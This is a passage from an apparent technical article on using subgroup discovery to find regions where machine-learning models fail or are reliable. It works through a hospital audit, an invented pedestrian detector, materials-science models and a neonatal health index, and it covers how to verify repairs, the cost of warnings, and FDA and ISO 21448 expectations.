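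With 2,000 training patients from the group, the model did about as well on that group as on many of the other 12 in the audit. The model's AUROC over all patients also rose. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the gap largely fixable, but every group in the audit had an AUROC below the chosen limit of 0.944, so a group that only matches the others is still below the limit.

Two thousand such patients are also hard to find. The evaluation set held a fifth of the encounters and included 562 patients from the group, so the training data, collected from all five hospitals over about six years, should contain about 2,250. The repair would use nearly 90% of them.

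The experiment doesn't fully separate two explanations for the improvement. The original model was trained on patients from one hospital, the extra patients came from the other four, and the test covered all five. The model may have improved because it was trained on more patients with both anemia and lung disease, or because it learned how the other hospitals record their data. Adding 2,000 patients from those four hospitals who don't have both conditions would show which explanation is right.

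Before paying for new data, a team can draw a learning curve by retraining with a quarter, half and all of the rainy-night images it already has. If the failure rate on rainy nights is still falling when all the images are used, more images will probably help. If it has levelled off, the existing images may lack something, such as unlit roads, or the camera may not capture enough detail in the rain. New cases can also come from a simulator. In SEDE, retraining on simulated images generated from the rules raised accuracy on real photographs.

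### Verifying a repair

The failure rate in a region often falls without any repair. Rule C's failure rate was 58% in the discovery set and 13% in the confirmation set, although nobody had changed the detector. A team that had retrained the detector in between could have credited the retraining with the whole drop. A test of a repair should therefore run both versions of the system on fresh cases.

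Cases from the region are not enough, because retraining changes the model everywhere. Suppose the team retrains the detector with rainy-night images and runs both versions on 10,000 new cases:

| Cases | Number | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 400 | 80 (20%) | 48 (12%) |
| Night and dry | 2,100 | 254 (12.1%) | 250 (11.9%) |
| Day and rain | 900 | 63 (7%) | 90 (10%) |
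| Day and dry | 6,600 | 387 (5.9%) | 391 (5.9%) |
| All | 10,000 | 784 (7.8%) | 779 (7.8%) |

The repair worked on rainy nights, but the new version misses more people on rainy days. The overall score barely changes because the two effects nearly cancel out. The tester therefore needs to check the region and its neighbours as well as the overall score. The most useful neighbours are cases that meet all but one of the rule's conditions, along with any similar situation that worries the team, such as fog at night.

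Both versions are tested on the same cases, so only the cases where their results differ help to compare them. Suppose the old version alone fails on 13 rainy-day cases and the new version alone fails on 40. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

A test on few cases from a neighbouring region may miss a real worsening. It is better to decide beforehand how much worsening is tolerable, and then test whether the data rule out that much. If the two versions disagree on 5% of the cases and are equally good, the tester needs about 770 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points in the failure rate (at the one-sided 5% level). After a successful repair, the tester should run the whole search again on new data, since the new version may have a failure region that no old rule describes.

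### The cost of a warning

If nobody can repair the detector soon, Rule A can trigger a review or a warning. It flags 4% of the cases and catches 12% of the failures. The detector handled 304 of the 400 flagged cases correctly, so about three in four didn't need a review or warning. On the confirmation set, the share was four in five.

Reviewers can also introduce failures. Suppose they correct 80% of the failures they see but wrongly overrule 5% of the correct outputs. They then fix about 77 of the 96 failures and create about 15 new ones, for a net reduction of 62, which lowers the overall failure rate from 8% to 7.4%. If they overruled 25% of the correct outputs, they would create 76 new failures, leaving essentially no gain. If reviewers correct a share *s* of the failures and the rule's precision is *p*, review adds more failures than it removes once they overrule more than *sp*/(1 −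 *p*) of the correct outputs. A team should measure both rates on cases with known answers before relying on the reviewers.

A driver can't review single images, so a warning light would stay on throughout a rainy night, even though the detector would be working most of that time. Drivers may learn to ignore it. They may also trust the detector too much when the light is off, although 704 of the 800 failures occur then. The failure rate without a warning is 7.3%, only slightly below the overall 8%.

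Eberlein and colleagues propose similar uses for the rules that MMDFast found, but do not report putting any into practice. For merge conflicts in PHP projects, one rule covers commits with parallel file changes and a short duration, and Eberlein and colleagues suggest assigning an extra reviewer to these commits. The rule's recall is 0.854 and its precision 0.325, so about two-thirds of the extra reviews would be of commits that the model got right.

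A rule for live use may contain only features that are available at the time of prediction. One proposal for patients with heart failure is that a clinician confirm the prediction if "time" is at most 132, age is above 68 or serum creatinine is above 2.7. In the well-known public dataset with these feature names, "time" is the number of days doctors followed the patient. Nobody knows that number when the patient arrives, so the condition on "time" cannot trigger a warning.

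### Restricting use to where a model works

Switching the detector off on rainy nights would prevent its 96 failures but also lose the 304 cases it handled correctly, so it makes sense only if something better takes over. A robotaxi company could instead keep its cars off the road on rainy nights.

Researchers who look for new materials have more freedom to choose which candidates to examine. *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science* (Sutton, Boley and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses subgroup discovery to find regions where a model does well. The models predict the formation energy, a measure of stability, of oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. Some of these compounds could serve as transparent electrical conductors in screens and solar cells.

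The three main models use the same learning method but describe the arrangement of atoms differently. MBTR records the distances between pairs of atoms, SOAP describes the density of atoms around each atom up to a cut-off distance, and the n-gram model counts chains of neighbouring atoms. Their average errors were almost equal, at 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom. The same compound can form several crystal structures, and a model can pick the wrong one if its error is above about 24.9 meV, which is half the average energy gap between the two most stable structures. Each model's error exceeded this limit on 13% to 16% of the test materials.

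The search for a reliable region went as follows:

1. Run the model on 600 test materials and compute the relative error for each.
2. Build conditions from properties that a chemist can read, such as the composition, the distances between atoms, and the shape of the *unit cell* (the box of atoms that repeats to form the crystal).
3. On 500 of the materials, find the rule with the highest impact, which is the share of materials covered times the difference between the average error overall and the average error in the region.
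4. Measure the errors in the region on the other 100 materials.
5. Repeat this with a different sixth of the materials held out each time, and keep the rule that most of the six runs return.

Impact is weighted relative accuracy with the sign reversed. For the invented detector, the rule "day and no low sun" covers 7,200 cases, of which 396 (5.5%) are failures, so its impact is 0.72 × (8% − 5.5%), or 1.8 percentage points.

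| Model | Reliable region | Materials covered | Average error (meV), all and region | Errors above 24.9 meV, all and region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | At least 50 atoms per unit cell, angle between the two longest sides at most 98.83°, average aluminium–oxygen distance at most 2.06 Å | 44% | 14.2 and 7.6 | 12.8% and 1.7% |
| SOAP | Longest side at most 3.87 times the shortest, angle between the two longest sides below 90.35°, angle between longest and shortest at least 88.68° | 78% | 14.1 and 11.7 | 13.3% and 9.0% |
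| n-gram | Middle side at least 5.59 Å, angle between the two longest sides below 90.35°, average aluminium–oxygen distance at most 2.06 Å and gallium–oxygen at most 2.07 Å | 52% | 14.7 and 10.2 | 16.2% and 10.8% |

MBTR gains the most. The 1.7% is about three of roughly 176 held-out materials, so the true share could be from below 1% to about 5%, but even 5% is far below 12.8%. Outside the region, the figures imply an average error of about 19 meV, with more than one in five predictions above the limit. A chemist who stays inside the region can use the model for screening, but has to exclude more than half of the materials, possibly including the best conductor.

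A model's errors could be smaller in a region just because the materials there have similar energies. Sutton and colleagues checked this with a measure that compares the errors with the variation in energy, where 1 is perfect. Inside each model's region, the measure rose from 0.83 to 0.88 for MBTR and from 0.83 to 0.86 for the n-gram model, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 for SOAP. The SOAP model is therefore only slightly better in its region once the smaller variation in energy is taken into account.

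Using each model only in its own region would help less than one might expect from how much the rules differ. The overlaps in the paper imply that nearly all of MBTR's region lies inside SOAP's and that about a fifth of the materials lie outside all three regions.

SOAP's rule also led to an experiment on why the model does worse on long, thin unit cells. One possible cause is that it uses only the surroundings within 10 Å of each atom. When the cut-off was raised to 20 Å, the search still returned a condition on the ratio of the sides, but at 30 Å, which is longer than any unit cell in the data, that condition disappeared. The cut-off influenced where SOAP was reliable, but this doesn't show that a longer cut-off makes the model better overall.

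Training a model only on materials from its reliable region does not always reduce its error there. The average error fell by 1.5 meV for MBTR and 1.0 meV for SOAP, but rose by 0.1 meV for the n-gram model. Materials outside a region can still help a model predict those inside it, so a team should not discard them without testing.

Chang, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative assessment of neonatal health using dried blood spot metabolite profiles*, searched for patients on whom a medical model does well. Their neural network turns the results of the routine newborn blood test into one index. The index should show which very premature infants will develop one of four serious conditions of the lungs, brain, bowel or eyes. The team looked for combinations of blood values that mark out infants for whom the index has a high AUROC. The selected groups contain about 20% of some 13,500 Californian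 infants. (The paper gives the total as both 13,536 and 13,356.)

In 3,299 infants from Ontario, the AUROC in the selected groups was between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on the condition. The team found these groups by running the search again on the Ontario data, so the result doesn't confirm the Californian groups. The team also compared groups with the same definition in both places, which is a better test. Most had similar AUROCs, and the largest differences were in the smallest groups. However, the definitions use ranks within each dataset, so "the highest fifth" of a substance can mean different blood levels in California and Ontario.

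This search penalized small groups only slightly. Chang and colleagues chose the exponent for group size separately for each condition, with values between 0.0575 and 0.085. In a score of Klösgen's form, halving a group's size with these exponents lowers its score by 4% to 6%. A hospital that used the index only for the selected infants would also need another way to assess the remaining 80%.

### What standards and regulators ask for

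Publishing a weakness can lead to changes elsewhere. The IIHS, for example, followed its finding about dark roads with a public night-time test. In January 2025, the FDA, the US regulator, issued nonbinding draft guidance on what manufacturers of medical devices that use AI should disclose. Manufacturers should describe performance across important subgroups, generally defined by patient characteristics such as sex, age and disease severity, by geographic site, and by data-collection equipment. They should give a confidence interval for every performance estimate and describe all known limitations, including those too mild for a formal warning.

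A confirmed failure rule belongs among the known limitations, with its interval from the confirmation set. It doesn't replace the standard subgroup results, because doctors may want to know how well a device works for women even if the search found no rule about sex. The FDA also recommends treating misunderstood information as a risk, so a test of whether readers understand the rule would be useful evidence.

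Searching for failure rules can conflict with the FDA's recommendation that test data be independent of the training data and kept away from the developers. If developers search the test set for failure rules and use them to retrain the model, that set becomes development data, and the final evaluation needs a new test set. Researchers from the FDA's device centre took part in the hospital audit, but this does not mean that the FDA accepts such a search as sufficient evidence.

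For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when glare impairs a sensor. It requires manufacturers to look for *triggering conditions*, which are conditions in a driving scenario that set off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. "Night and rain" is a good candidate, but Rule A doesn't establish that it is a triggering condition, because a missed pedestrian in one image may be harmless if the detector finds the person in the next. The manufacturer has to work out how the failure affects braking and steering and whether it could lead to a collision, and consider how often the situation occurs and how severe the harm would be. The standard also covers hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about yet, which a search limited to recorded features cannot rule out.

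### When a search finds nothing

A search that returns no significant rule may have had too few cases to find one. Suppose the search uses a Bonferroni correction for 10,700 rules, and the detector fails on 24% of the cases in some region, against a base rate of 8%. With 400 cases from the region, the search would almost certainly find it. With 100 cases, the chance is about six in ten, and with 50 it is one in eight. A report of a search that found no significant rule should give the smallest region the search could reliably have found, along with the features and maximum rule length it used.

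The data may also lack the relevant cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV but is evaluated on data with few or no such patients.

Sometimes a weak region exists in the data but has no short description. The first stage of AFISP can reveal such a region because it measures the model's AUROC on smaller and smaller shares of the patients with the highest predicted errors. If the AUROC drops steeply but AFISP finds no rule, the model has a weakness that the available conditions cannot describe. If the AUROC stays nearly flat, the chosen features reveal no weak group.

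A bad model can produce a flat curve. Besides the three main models, Sutton and colleagues tested one that uses only a material's composition and ignores how its atoms are arranged. Its average error was 65.5 meV, and the best region the search found had an error of 60.2 meV. The search found hardly any difference between regions because the model was poor nearly everywhere.
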